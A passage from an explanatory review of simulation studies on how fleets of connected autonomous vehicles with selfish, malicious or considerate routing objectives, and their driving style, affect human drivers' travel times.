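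Human drivers benefited when traffic was intermediate. The published article is inconsistent about whether CAVs were faster or slower than human drivers in that case. A caption in the article and one in a shorter version by Jamróz and colleagues indicate that CAVs were slower, which also fits the main experiment's results for large fleets.

Jamróz and colleagues expect the effects to be stronger in real cities, where people choose less consistently and a fleet has more routes to exploit. But a real operator could not predict every human driver's choice or calculate travel times from a simple formula, and navigation apps would help people notice when a route had become slow. The model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size or the 25% threshold.

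### Fleets that make travel times unpredictable

The selfish fleet settles into a stable pattern, but large malicious and disruptive fleets keep traffic changing. Their operator predicts which route most human drivers will take and sends CAVs there to slow them down. Human drivers need many trips over several days to learn that the route is slow and move to the other one, while the operator can respond the next morning. Travel times on a route cluster around two values, one for days when the fleet uses it heavily and one for days when it doesn't.

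*Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) proves that, with two identical routes and human drivers who minimise their own time, a malicious fleet does the most harm by putting all its cars on one route, chosen at random. As a constructed example, suppose there are 100 human drivers and 100 CAVs, and each route takes 5 × (1 + (n/100)²) minutes when n vehicles use it. If both groups split evenly, every trip takes 10 minutes. If all CAVs take one route, that route takes 16.25 minutes and the other takes 6.25. Human drivers don't know which route the CAVs chose, so they still split evenly and average 11.25 minutes.

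The CAVs themselves need 16.25 minutes, so such a fleet seems to make no commercial sense. But in another experiment by Jamróz and colleagues, where people could switch each day between driving and joining the fleet, malicious and disruptive fleets ended up with the largest CAV shares. A selfish fleet typically ended up with a share of about 20% if riding in a CAV had no benefit besides travel time. CAV passengers then had shorter trips than before, while human drivers had longer ones.

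An operator that only wants more customers may therefore benefit from making human drivers' trips unpredictable. In *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025) study people who differ in how much they like being driven. Someone who enjoys it might experience a 10-minute CAV trip as 7 minutes, and someone who dislikes it as 12.

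Suppose 160 CAVs and 40 human drivers use the same two identical routes. If everyone splits evenly, every trip takes 10 minutes. To a customer who dislikes CAVs, the trip feels like 12 minutes, so they go back to driving. If the operator instead sends 60 CAVs down one route and 100 down the other, tossing a coin each day to decide which route gets more, the routes take 8.2 and 12.2 minutes. Human drivers can't tell which will be faster before they leave, so they average 10.2 minutes.

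The operator always gives reluctant customers the fast route, which feels like 9.8 minutes to them. Customers who enjoy the ride get the slow route, which feels like 8.5 minutes. Both groups stay, even though the fleet's average trip takes 10.7 minutes, longer than the human drivers' average. Human drivers lose only 0.2 minutes on average, but they have to allow for a 12-minute trip every day.

If people's attitudes to CAVs are similar, the operator often doesn't need this strategy and can win every customer by choosing the same routes human drivers would. The paper mostly analyses situations in which everybody has joined the fleet. The unpredictable travel times then delay no human drivers, because none are left, but they discourage people from going back to driving.

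Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026), in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, simulated 200 drivers over 300 days, with operators who earn money in proportion to their number of users. A single fleet won more customers with random routing than by spreading its cars evenly, the most efficient pattern on two identical routes. With two competing fleets, the results were mixed. The random strategies worked better when the fleet promised customers half the realistically achievable travel time.

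The strategy depends on human drivers not knowing which route is slow until they have chosen. A navigation app with live traffic data could show them, at least once the first cars of the morning had slowed down. More human drivers would then take the fast route, which would narrow the difference in travel time between the routes and leave the operator less to offer reluctant customers.

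## Does the fleet's objective decide who loses time?

In the two-route models, the fleet operator could calculate the best split of its vehicles exactly, so a new objective usually led to new routes. On a street map, CAVs must learn their routes, and an objective matters only if it changes what they learn. Two simulation studies varied the CAVs' reward on real maps. In both, CAVs that minimised only their own travel time arrived sooner than before, while human drivers arrived later on average. Including other people's travel time in the reward made almost no difference in one study and cut the time human drivers lost by about a third in the other.

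### Six objectives in Csömör

In the Csömör study, first presented in 2024, Akman and colleagues let 1,200 human drivers learn their routes for 1,000 simulated days. Then 377 of them, picked at random, switched to CAVs. The CAVs trained for 3,000 days while the other 823 drivers kept their habits, and then both groups learned for a final 2,000 days. Each CAV had its own neural network and learned only from its own trips.

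A CAV tries to make the following score as small as possible:

score = φ₁ × own time + φ₂ × CAV average + φ₃ × human average + φ₄ × average of all vehicles

The weights φ₁ to φ₄ define the objective. The averages cover only traffic within five minutes of the CAV's departure. The table compares travel times over the last 100 days with those just before the switch, averaged over three runs. A positive number means time saved.

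| Objective | What each CAV minimises | CAVs | Human drivers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own time | +4.57% | −0.70% | +0.96% |
| Competitive | 2 × own time − human average | +4.59% | −0.75% | +0.93% |
| Collaborative | Half own time, half CAV average | +4.28% | −0.71% | +0.86% |
| Social | Half own time, half average of all | +4.21% | −0.66% | +0.87% |
| Altruistic | Average of all | −23.06% | +0.27% | −7.06% |
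| Malicious | − human average | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

The names differ from those in the two-route model of Jamróz and colleagues, where "social" meant minimising everyone's time and "altruistic" meant minimising only human drivers' time.

If all the percentages refer to the same starting average, human drivers lost about one minute for every three that selfish CAVs saved. Malicious CAVs lost three minutes for every minute they added to human drivers' travel times. Altruistic CAVs lost 39 minutes for every minute that human drivers saved.

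The 0.70% loss could arise simply because the 823 remaining human drivers had slower trips to begin with. If trip times differ between drivers as much as the quickest empty-road times do, a random split would typically put these drivers' average trip time about 0.8% above or below the average for all 1,200. The true loss could therefore be close to zero or twice as large. Comparisons between the rows avoid this problem. Human drivers were about 1 percentage point slower with selfish CAVs than with altruistic ones, and almost 5 points slower with malicious CAVs than with selfish ones.

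### Why four objectives gave almost the same result

The first four objectives produced nearly identical results, although one of them rewards a CAV for helping everybody and another for delaying human drivers. The use of averages probably explains this. About 200 cars set off in a typical ten-minute window. If a social CAV delays one of them by a minute, the average travel time of all vehicles rises by only 1/200 of a minute. A minute of somebody else's time therefore counts about 1/200 as much as a minute of the CAV's own. A competitive CAV gains even less from delaying one human driver, so in practice both types act selfishly.

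An altruistic CAV counts everyone's travel time equally, including its own, but its route barely affects the average, which changes much more when hundreds of other drivers choose differently. The CAV therefore can't separate the effect of its own choice from the effects of theirs. This is the credit assignment problem again, and it would explain why CAVs meant to minimise everyone's travel time increased it by 7%.

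With the published settings, CAVs picked a route at random on less than 0.01% of days by the end, so they had learned the slow routes rather than trying them at random. The altruistic result is therefore weak evidence about what altruistic routing would do if CAVs learned to do it well. Malicious CAVs have the same difficulty recognising their own effect, but they can slow traffic without finding a good route.

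### Crowding the best road

For one pair of starting point and destination, Akman and colleagues show which of three routes each group took. The routes take 2.08, 1.39 and 3.22 minutes on empty roads. In traffic, the first was the most attractive, and CAVs under the first four objectives crowded onto it. Once human drivers could learn again, slightly more of them took the third route, the least attractive. The CAVs took a route that people already used, but they took it more consistently and pushed some human drivers off it.

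This was easier because the simulated people pick routes at random, with higher probabilities for routes they expect to be faster, so a CAV can beat them by consistently choosing a fast route. If the route-choice formula uses minutes, as the paper's travel times do, a driver of medium sensitivity who expected the empty-road times would take the slowest of these three routes about 19% of the time.

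Altruistic CAVs spread over all three routes. This made the second route more attractive, and some human drivers moved to it from the other two. Malicious CAVs used the long third route more than other CAVs did. Cars on it have the right of way at the junction just before the destination, so a CAV there can hold up a whole queue on the other routes.

The effects differed between the four combinations of starting point and destination because each has its own routes and give-way junctions. Human travel times also varied widely between runs on trips from one of the two starting points, but were fairly consistent on trips from the other. Part of the apparent difference between neighbourhoods may therefore be due to chance.

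All the percentages in the table come from the period after human drivers had started learning again, so the selfish CAVs' gain did not disappear within 2,000 days of people being able to respond. Malicious CAVs became better at delaying human drivers in that period. But the CAVs were still learning too, so the improvement could have come from 2,000 more days of practice rather than from human drivers changing their behavior. Another run in which human drivers kept their old habits throughout would separate the two explanations.

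### A price on delaying others

In their 2026 study, Psarou and colleagues gave CAVs a more precise signal. Instead of an average over many vehicles, the reward includes the marginal cost, which they obtain by simulating the day again without the CAV:

reward = − own time − β × marginal cost

The weight β determines how much delay to other vehicles counts. With β = 0.1, a CAV should accept an extra minute only if this saves more than ten minutes in total across all other vehicles.

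The experiments use the street maps of Ingolstadt and Provins. Human drivers learn for 300 days. Some of them then switch to CAVs, which train for 10,000 days and then spend another 100 days following the routes they have learned. Each CAV learns separately using REINFORCE, a method that makes route choices more likely when they are followed by high rewards.

With β = 0, human drivers lost time in both towns at every CAV share tested, while CAVs were faster than the human drivers they had replaced. The following results are for Ingolstadt with a 40% CAV share. The last row is calculated from the paper's rounded differences.

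| β | Human drivers | CAVs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.66% | +3.74% | +0.50% |
| 0.1 | −1.06% | +3.79% | +0.88% |
| 0.2 | about −1.0% | about +2.5% | about +0.4% |

A weight of 0.1 removed a little over a third of the human drivers' loss, or roughly 1.5 seconds on a trip of about four minutes. This improvement is large compared with the variation between the three runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The CAVs' results changed by only 0.05 percentage points, which is far too little to count as a gain because they varied by about 0.7 points between runs. The safer conclusion is that the small weight did not slow the CAVs, although Psarou and colleagues report that they did slightly better with it in both towns.

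At β = 0.5, human drivers in Ingolstadt did better still, but CAVs and traffic as a whole did worse. In Provins, the same happened at β = 1.

### Why a little regard for others can help the CAVs

A small weight mainly matters when two routes take the CAV almost the same time but delay other travellers by different amounts. Suppose a CAV can take a 6-minute route on which it delays others by a total of 3 minutes, or a 6.1-minute route on which it delays them by a total of half a minute. With β = 0.1, the first route scores 6 + 0.3 = 6.3 and the second 6.1 + 0.05 = 6.15, so the CAV takes the second. This adds 6 seconds to its passenger's trip and saves other travellers two and a half minutes in total.

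At a 40% CAV share, about a minute of that saving would go to people in other CAVs if the delays fall evenly on all traffic. If every CAV makes the same kind of choice, each passenger loses 6 seconds to their own car's detour but gains more from other CAVs' detours. CAVs that each minimise their own time would not reach this outcome, because each would still save 6 seconds by returning to the quicker route.

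The benefit to CAVs runs out as the weight grows. In the earlier example of two roads, with 400 CAVs and 600 human drivers who don't change roads, the averages would be as follows:

| β | CAV average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.4 min | 20.4 min |
| 0.1 | 20.1 min | 20.3 min |
| 0.5 | 19.8 min | 19.9 min |
| 1 | 20.0 min | 19.6 min |

Up to a weight of about 0.5, CAVs gain by delaying each other less. At higher weights, they mostly make room for human drivers.

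Regard for others may also make learning easier, as it did in the network with the priority road. In the 2025 experiment in St. Arnoult, Psarou and colleagues trained ten CAVs for only 300 days with a weight of 0.3. Six had shorter trips than with the selfish reward, and the other four had trips up to 2 seconds longer. Most of the fleet's gain came from one car, whose trip fell from 400 to 393 seconds. That car may not have found its best route with the selfish reward because the training was so short.

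### Why more regard made traffic worse

The Ingolstadt results at large weights are puzzling because total travel time was already higher at β = 0.2 than at 0.1. At β = 1, a CAV's own time and the delay it causes count equally, so its reward reflects exactly how much its presence adds to everyone's total travel time. In standard traffic models with fixed human routes, that total can only fall or stay the same as β rises from 0 to 1. In the example above, the average over all 1,000 vehicles falls from 20.4 to 19.8 minutes.

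A likely cause is noise in the marginal cost, which adds up changes in 1,034 other trips. Removing one car can alter who catches a green light several junctions away. Human drivers also change routes from day to day, so the marginal cost of the same CAV route can swing widely from one day to the next. A larger β multiplies these swings and gives relatively less weight to the CAV's own travel time, which is the steadier part of the reward. The altruistic CAVs in Csömör in effect had a weight of 1 and an even noisier signal, and they made traffic much slower.

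If this explanation is right, the best weight depends on the learning method, and longer training or averaging over several reruns would make larger weights useful. Psarou and colleagues did not test this explanation. Junctions and traffic lights could also create several stable patterns in which no CAV can reduce the total by changing its route alone, and the CAVs could get stuck in a poor one.

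### Fewer reruns, and passengers who pay

Calculating the marginal cost of all 414 or so CAVs in Ingolstadt takes about 4.1 million extra simulations. To reduce this number, Psarou and colleagues tried including the marginal cost only in the rewards of the CAVs whose routes most affect total travel time. They first simulated 800,000 days with many different combinations of routes. For each CAV, they averaged the total travel time separately for the days it took each route. A CAV has a high impact if these averages differ a lot.

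The table includes the 800,000 simulations for the ranking wherever the selection needed them. All rows except the first use β = 0.1.

| CAVs that count delays to others | Extra simulations | Human drivers | These CAVs | Other CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1.66% | – | +3.74% |
| 10%, at random | 0.4 million | −1.60% | +3.45% | +3.78% |
| 10% with most impact | 1.2 million | −1.50% | −0.18% | +4.21% |
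| 40% with most impact | 2.5 million | −1.25% | +3.30% | +4.10% |
| 50% with most impact | 2.9 million | −1.17% | +3.51% | +4.05% |
| All | 4.1 million | −1.06% | +3.79% | – |

Selecting the top-ranked 40% of CAVs saves about 40% of the simulations and keeps about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers. The advance is modest because the benefit shrinks almost as fast as the number of simulations. Every version, including the one that picks CAVs at random, reduces human drivers' loss by 0.13 to 0.17 percentage points per million simulations. The ranking would be more useful if an operator could reuse it for several rounds of training.

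Some CAV passengers also lose time under this selection. When only the top 10% had objectives that included delays to others, those 41 or so cars were 0.18% slower than the human drivers they had replaced, while the other CAVs were 4.21% faster. Psarou and colleagues conclude that CAVs that consider others may themselves be worse off.

The size of the sacrifice is uncertain, though, because the paper doesn't report how the same 41 cars did when all CAVs were selfish. The average for all CAVs was almost the same in both cases, so either the other CAVs gained about as much as these cars gave up, or these cars had gained little when all CAVs were selfish. High-impact cars may be ones with long trips through busy junctions and few good alternatives.

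Either way, a company would have trouble selling such a service. A passenger who knew their car was one of those selected could switch to a competitor whose cars were all selfish, and would benefit from the considerate cars that remained. Applying the reward to every CAV avoids this inequality within the fleet, but passengers could still switch to a competing fleet.

### The same town with the opposite result

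Selfish CAVs in Ingolstadt were 12% to 14% slower on average than human drivers had been before in the Urban Routing Benchmark, but 3.74% faster in the 2026 study. Both studies used 1,035 vehicles, a 40% CAV share and four routes per driver.

The reward can't explain the difference. Akman and colleagues trained two of the benchmark's four algorithms, IPPO and IQL, to minimise each CAV's own time, as in the 2026 study with β = 0. They trained the other two to minimise the group's time. All four made CAVs slower. Differences in training length probably don't explain it either, because QMIX did no better after 20,000 days of training than after 6,000.

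The difference in measurement explains little of the gap of about 16 to 18 percentage points. The 2026 study compares CAVs with the human drivers they replaced, while the benchmark compares them with the average of all drivers. In a random split of Ingolstadt's drivers, this might shift the result by about 2 percentage points.

The CAVs' information is a more likely explanation than the fleet's objective. In the benchmark, a CAV has data on which routes earlier vehicles took. In the 2026 study, it has an estimated travel time for each route, based on earlier vehicles with the same starting point and destination. The estimate is easier to use than the list of routes. But Ingolstadt has only about three vehicles for each pair of starting point and destination, so many CAVs there have no earlier vehicle to learn from, and in Provins almost no CAV has one. CAVs without one must have relied mostly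 on knowing which route was usually fast.

REINFORCE may also suit the task better than the benchmark's algorithms, or have better settings. The task is only to choose one route per day, and REINFORCE is a simple method with fewer parts that can go wrong than algorithms built for long sequences of actions.

Finally, the human drivers in the 2026 study may have been easier to outperform. In the benchmark, human drivers take the route they expect to be fastest. In the 2026 study, they draw a route from fixed probabilities each day, so on some days they take a slow one, as in Csömör. A CAV that always takes the best of the four routes would then save time without any coordination. One way to test this would be to run the benchmark's simplest rule, which always takes the route that is quickest on empty roads, in the 2026 setup. That rule left CAVs slower than human drivers in the benchmark. If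 it made them faster in the 2026 setup, the human drivers' poorer route choices would explain much of the difference. Psarou and colleagues don't report such a run.

### A planner that routes CAVs for everyone

Researchers studied fleets with a public purpose before they tested selfish ones on street maps. In *Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) gave a single planner control over all CAVs, with the objective of minimising the time that all vehicles spend in traffic. In the model, some human drivers shift every minute towards the routes that currently look faster.

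The model divides roads into sections that can each pass a limited number of cars. A queue forms when more cars reach a bottleneck than can get through, and it can persist even after arrivals fall to the bottleneck's capacity. The same traffic can therefore settle into a fast pattern with clear roads or a slow one with long queues, and a selfish driver has no reason to change in either. A planner with enough CAVs can move traffic from the slow pattern to the fast one.

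One simulated test used three motorway routes from downtown Los Angeles to the San Fernando Valley, with 60% CAVs and traffic at 95% of the roads' capacity. When every car took the quickest route for itself, cars avoided the longest route until the other two were jammed, and the queue kept growing. The planner, trained by trial and error, sent CAVs along the longest route early, and the queue stayed short even when random accidents closed lanes.

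The extra travel time falls on CAV passengers. Lazar and colleagues prove that once traffic has settled, every route used only by CAVs takes at least as long as the routes human drivers use. They assume that a city would persuade the fleet's owner to cooperate, for example with payments.

The experiment can't show whether human drivers would be faster than before CAVs arrived. It compares two ways of routing the same mix of vehicles, and its CAVs keep a one-second gap to the car ahead instead of the two seconds human drivers keep. With 50% CAVs or fewer, the same traffic exceeded the capacity of the three routes however the planner directed it, so a city with only human drivers would have had growing queues from the start.

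Yi and Wei later proved that traffic can settle into the same patterns without a central planner as with one if each CAV fully counts the delay it causes. This holds provided that each extra car slows a road by at least as much as the previous one did. Their result suggests that β = 1 is the right target in principle, even if the CAVs in Ingolstadt and Provins could not learn to use it.

They also identify a case in which altruistic CAVs leave total travel time unchanged. If all routes take the same time when empty, and delays grow with the same power of traffic on every route, the fastest route for the driver is also the best one for everyone. Altruistic CAVs and selfish human drivers therefore rank the routes identically.

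More CAVs don't always bring more benefit either. In *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), a planner directs CAVs through a bottleneck. As the CAV share grows, total travel time stays constant over some ranges and falls only at certain thresholds. A policy that would work with a larger fleet could therefore bring a city no improvement for years.

*A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lets the planner recommend routes to human drivers as well and uses a refundable toll to encourage them to follow. Since drivers respond differently to tolls, the system adjusts its model of their behaviour as it goes. *When Competition Helps* (2025) considers several planners, such as Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, that each route their own vehicles, and looks for strategies that would still lead to the most efficient traffic pattern.

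### Do fixed human habits overstate the harm?

In the 2026 study, human drivers keep the same route probabilities during training and the 100 test days. This assumption is reasonable for training, which takes place in a simulator before any CAV is on the road, but harder to justify for the test, which represents traffic after deployment. The Ann Arbor estimates suggest that real commuters would have changed their expectations noticeably within 100 trips. The 1.66% loss in Ingolstadt is therefore best read as an early effect, before people have adapted.

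For a selfish fleet, this early figure probably overstates the lasting loss, because human drivers whose usual road has filled up can switch to another. In the two-route model of Jamróz and colleagues, such switching undid more than half of the extra traffic on the short route. However, drivers who switch slow down the people already on the new road, so switching can also increase the loss. In the network with the priority road, it left everybody in the slower of two stable patterns.

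Assuming that human drivers keep fixed habits probably also makes the remedy look better than it is. If CAVs leave a busy road to reduce delay for others, human drivers may refill it, as in the two-road example. Some of the benefit that human drivers in Ingolstadt got from the marginal-cost reward could then disappear.

A fleet could plan for these reactions. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* describes Stackelberg routing, in which the operator predicts which routes human drivers will settle on in response to the fleet's routes, and chooses the fleet's routes accordingly. Lazar and colleagues' planner could learn to do this because the simulated drivers were responding during its training, but CAVs trained among drivers who never change their behavior can't.

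Evidence from real streets can't settle the matter yet because no large-scale data follow human drivers over time at different CAV shares, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026). A simulation could at least show how much the assumption matters. It could fix the CAVs' routes after they finish training in Ingolstadt, then let human drivers start learning again, once with selfish CAVs and once with considerate ones. A control run would include only human drivers.

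## Does the way autonomous vehicles drive slow the traffic around them?

In the routing experiments, CAVs and human drivers drove the same way, so CAVs could delay others only through their choice of route. Real CAVs may leave a longer or shorter gap to the car ahead, brake earlier or accelerate more gently than human drivers do. These differences can delay the cars behind them even if every CAV takes the route its passenger used to drive.

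### Headway and lane capacity

A car's headway is its time gap to the car ahead, measured from front bumper to front bumper. The headways in a lane determine how many cars can pass in an hour:

lane capacity = 3,600 ÷ mean headway in seconds

Suppose human drivers keep a headway of 1.5 seconds, which gives a capacity of 2,400 cars an hour. If cautious CAVs that keep 2.0 seconds replace 40% of the cars, the mean headway rises to 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 1.7 seconds, and capacity falls to about 2,118 cars an hour. If the CAVs keep 1.0 second instead, the mean headway falls to 1.3 seconds and capacity rises to about 2,769.

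Drivers notice the difference only when the road is busy. If 2,000 cars arrive each hour, no queue forms in any of these cases. If 2,250 arrive, the lane can handle them when all the drivers are human, but with the cautious CAVs a queue grows by 132 cars an hour. A driver who joins it after an hour waits almost 4 minutes.

This delay is an externality. A CAV that leaves an extra half-second gap makes every car behind it in the queue wait half a second longer, which adds up to 100 seconds if there are 200 cars behind it. But CAV passengers wait in the same queue as human drivers, so cautious driving delays both groups by about the same amount per trip.

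### Who follows whom

A CAV may keep a shorter headway behind another CAV than behind a human driver, because the CAV ahead can signal that it is about to brake. Suppose CAVs keep 1.0 second behind each other and 2.0 seconds behind human drivers, who always keep 1.5 seconds. If the cars are in random order, capacity first falls and then rises with the CAV share:

| CAV share | Mean headway | Cars per hour |
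|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 s | 2,400 |
| 10% | 1.54 s | 2,338 |
| 25% | 1.56 s | 2,304 |
| 50% | 1.50 s | 2,400 |
| 90% | 1.14 s | 3,158 |
| 100% | 1.00 s | 3,600 |

When few cars are CAVs, most CAVs follow a human driver and keep the long headway. If CAVs and human drivers each kept a fixed headway, the mean headway would change linearly with the CAV share, and capacity could only rise or only fall as that share grew.

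The order of the cars also affects capacity. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) describes this order with a clustering intensity, which is 0 when CAVs and human-driven cars are randomly ordered and 1 when they are completely separate. In the example, with a 40% CAV share in random order, capacity is 2,338 cars an hour, slightly lower than with human drivers only. With a clustering intensity of 0.5, more CAVs follow other CAVs, and capacity is 2,535 cars an hour.

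### Simulations that raise the CAV share in steps

Ahnan and Yun (2026), in *Traffic Flow Analysis in Mixed Environments With Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, simulated a stretch of about 1.5 km of the Harbour Toll Road in Jakarta, with three lanes in each direction and entry and exit ramps. They raised the share of cautious CAVs in steps of 10 percentage points, using driving settings from the CoEXist project.

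| CAV share | Average delay | Average speed | Longest queue | Vehicles counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54 s | 47 km/h | 357 m | 1,294 |
| 10% | 91 s | 28 km/h | 472 m | 1,074 |
| 40% | 55 s | 32 km/h | 310 m | 1,423 |
| 90% | 16 s | 40 km/h | 147 m | 3,118 |
| 100% | 20 s | 63 km/h | – | 4,318 |

The averages cover all vehicles, but human drivers almost certainly lost time when CAVs made up 10% of traffic. If human drivers' average delay had stayed at 54 seconds, the CAVs' average delay would have had to be 424 seconds for the overall average to reach 91, which is hard to believe on such a short road.

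The size of these effects is less certain. At a 40% CAV share, delay returns to its original level but average speed is a third lower, so the two measures may cover different parts of the road. Ahnan and Yun also list a 5-second headway for human drivers, which would limit a lane to 720 cars an hour, less than a third of the capacity in the example above. If the simulation used this value, even cautious CAVs would probably follow more closely than human drivers, and high CAV shares would look better than they should. The extra delay at 10% would then have to come from something other than long CAV headways, perhaps conflicts where cars merge.

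Bamdad Mehrabani, Erdmann and colleagues (2023), in *A multiclass simulation-based dynamic traffic assignment model for mixed traffic flow*, found improvement at every CAV share. They simulated 7,200 vehicles in SUMO on an artificial network with 100 junctions and raised the CAV share in steps of 20 percentage points. CAVs kept a minimum headway of 0.9 seconds, versus 1.0 for human drivers. They also accelerated faster and stopped 1.5 metres behind the car ahead instead of 2.5.

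Total travel time fell from 2,510 hours without CAVs to 2,186 at a 20% CAV share and 1,497 with only CAVs. Average speed rose from 29 to 37.5 km/h. These figures also combine both groups, but human drivers probably saved time at the 20% share. If they hadn't, travel times in CAVs would have had to fall by about 65% to produce the 13% fall in the total.

Shorter headways alone can hardly explain that fall. With 20% CAVs, the mean minimum headway drops only from 1.0 to 0.98 seconds, which adds 2% to capacity. The faster acceleration probably helped at junctions. The CAVs also chose routes to reduce everyone's total travel time, and half of them could change route during the trip, so the result reflects route choice as well as driving style.

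The two studies assume very different headways for human drivers, 5 seconds and 1 second, and they also assume how CAVs will drive. Measurements of real cars are therefore better evidence about the vehicles now on the road.

### How current automated cars follow

Lyu and colleagues used recordings of automated and human-driven cars from several public collections, including data from Waymo and Lyft. They divided the recordings into more than 10 million overlapping four-second segments and fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each one. This formula calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and how fast it is closing that gap. They then simulated traffic with the fitted behaviour. The automated cars in the data don't coordinate with each other.

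The formula also shows why headway depends on speed. At speeds well below the driver's desired speed, the gap in steady traffic is roughly the stationary gap plus speed times the desired time gap. A 5-metre car with a stationary gap of 2 metres and a desired time gap of 1.2 seconds occupies 5 + 2 + 12 = 19 metres at 10 m/s (36 km/h), so its headway is 1.9 seconds and the lane carries about 1,900 cars an hour. At 20 m/s, it occupies 31 metres, so its headway is 1.55 seconds and the lane carries about 2,300 cars an hour.

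Automated cars kept longer headways than human drivers at 10 m/s (36 km/h), but shorter ones at 20 and 30 m/s (72 and 108 km/h). In the simulations, more CAVs therefore reduced traffic flow at low speed and increased it at medium and high speeds. Once traffic became congested, a lane with only automated cars carried less traffic than any other mixture shown. Lyu and colleagues conclude that these cars don't raise capacity in the slow, congested conditions where extra capacity is most needed in a city.

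Average speeds in the Urban Routing Benchmark's three towns were around 30 km/h, close to the speed at which the automated cars drove more cautiously. The benchmark gave CAVs and human drivers the same driving style, so it may have understated delays, at least at busy junctions.

The reversal at higher speeds is less certain. Fast recordings of automated cars often come from motorways and slow ones from other surroundings, so the shorter headways could partly reflect the road instead of the software. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) compares automated and human-driven cars in the same dense neighbourhood, which has many traffic lights and pedestrians. Automated cars kept longer headways than human drivers in some situations, but in others, signals and queues made the headways similar. However, the dataset contains few automated cars.

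Human drivers may recover some of the lost capacity by following automated cars more closely. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarises three earlier studies, one based on Waymo data, that found shorter headways behind automated cars. In the example with 40% cautious CAVs, 24% of all cars are human-driven cars behind a CAV if the order is random. If those drivers kept a headway of 1.3 seconds instead of 1.5, capacity would rise from 2,118 to about 2,179 cars an hour, recovering about a fifth of the loss.

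Such drivers could also make traffic less steady. Two of the three studies found that people varied their speed more or drove more erratically behind automated cars. In the third, people also accepted smaller gaps when interacting with an automated car, which the researchers attributed to people taking advantage of its defensive driving. A car that cuts in front of a CAV may force it and the cars behind it to slow down until the CAV has its long gap back.

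### Stop-and-go waves

A driver who slows slightly can cause a traffic jam far behind. If each following driver brakes a little harder than the one ahead, the disturbance grows from car to car until somebody has to stop. The jam then moves backwards along the road as cars join it at the rear and leave it at the front. If each driver brakes a little less than the one ahead, the disturbance dies out.

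Small differences between cars compound because each car multiplies the disturbance it receives. Suppose a car slows by 2 km/h and 99 others follow. If each follower amplifies the change by 1%, the last one slows by 2 × 1.01⁹⁹ ≈ 5.4 km/h, compared with about 0.7 km/h if each reduces it by 1%.

Lyu and colleagues calculated how much columns of 100 cars amplify disturbances. In most conditions, automated cars were more likely than human drivers to amplify slow disturbances, although both did so at low speed. Amplification was strongest when CAVs made up a large share of the cars and drove in unbroken groups. In the worst mixtures, one column in twenty amplified a disturbance at least 3.5-fold at 10 m/s and 1.4-fold at 20 m/s. Disturbances hardly grew at 30 m/s.

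The simulated cars then drove on a ring road, a closed loop with a single lane. At the two higher speed settings, traffic with many CAVs in groups had a higher peak flow, but its flow fell more sharply once the road became too full. Bands of slow traffic formed and moved backwards at roughly 2 to 3 m/s. Nobody can overtake on a single lane, so human drivers and CAVs both have to slow down in these bands. Lyu and colleagues don't report separate travel times for human drivers.

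Longer headways would reduce road capacity and might not solve the problem. Lyu and colleagues recommend changing how automated cars respond when the car ahead changes speed. They also warn that short tests with few cars can miss the problem, because the disturbances that grow take a minute or longer to rise and fall.

### A few CAVs that smooth traffic

Developers can also train CAVs to prevent jams. Ha, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging the Capabilities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated two motorway sections where lanes end. In the less congested one, 5 of the 50 vehicles were CAVs. A central program controlled the CAVs' acceleration. Its reward rose as more vehicles got through and fell when speeds varied a lot before the bottleneck.

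The program learned to make CAVs in a lane that was about to end accelerate and merge early, and to make CAVs in the continuing lanes slow down to open gaps for merging human drivers. Ha and colleagues divided the road and the time into cells of 50 metres by 10 seconds. The average speed was below 8 km/h in 10 cells with the trained CAVs and in 15 cells when the CAVs drove by a fixed formula.

In the second simulation, four lanes narrowed to one, and 10 of the 140 vehicles (7%) were CAVs. Opening gaps no longer helped much, because too many cars had to merge. Instead, the CAVs drove slowly several hundred metres before the bottleneck, so that cars reached it at a rate it could handle. In each of ten test runs, more vehicles got through than with the fixed formula.

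The fixed formula is the Intelligent Driver Model, which also controlled the simulated human drivers' speed, so the comparison is close to one with CAV-free traffic. Human drivers as a group very likely benefited, since they made up at least 90% of traffic. But Ha and colleagues don't report human drivers' travel times separately, and those stuck behind a CAV that was making room for others may have lost time.

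Even one autonomous car may be enough to damp stop-and-go waves in some conditions. Yi and Wei cite 2017 work by Cui and colleagues on a single car that does this. But the road layout can change the result. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Cummins and colleagues in which a method for dissolving waves worked differently on a ring road than on a straight one.

These findings are compatible with the measurements of current cars, because Ha and colleagues trained instantly communicating CAVs to relieve a bottleneck, while the automated cars in the recordings had no such task. The trained CAVs sometimes delay their own passengers, so the results show what CAVs could do if somebody paid for it or required it.

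### More capacity, longer trips

Even if CAVs keep shorter headways and raise the capacity of every road they use, travel times could still increase, because drivers change routes when some roads become faster. Mehr and Horowitz (2019) study this in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, where CAVs and human drivers each take their own fastest route until traffic reaches a user equilibrium. Their formula for the capacity of a road with mixed traffic gives the same result as averaging the headways.

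They prove that more CAVs cannot increase total travel time if all traffic has the same starting point and destination and CAVs raise capacity by the same proportion on every road. If either condition fails, the total can rise.

Their smallest example has three places, A, B and C, and three one-way roads. The numbers of cars here are 100 times the paper's, and travel times are in minutes. The roads from A to B and from B to C each take n/100 minutes, where n is the number of cars on that road. The direct road from A to C takes 90 + n/100 minutes. Every morning, 1,700 people drive from A to B, 9,000 from B to C and 2,000 from A to C. Only the last group can choose between the direct road and the route through B.

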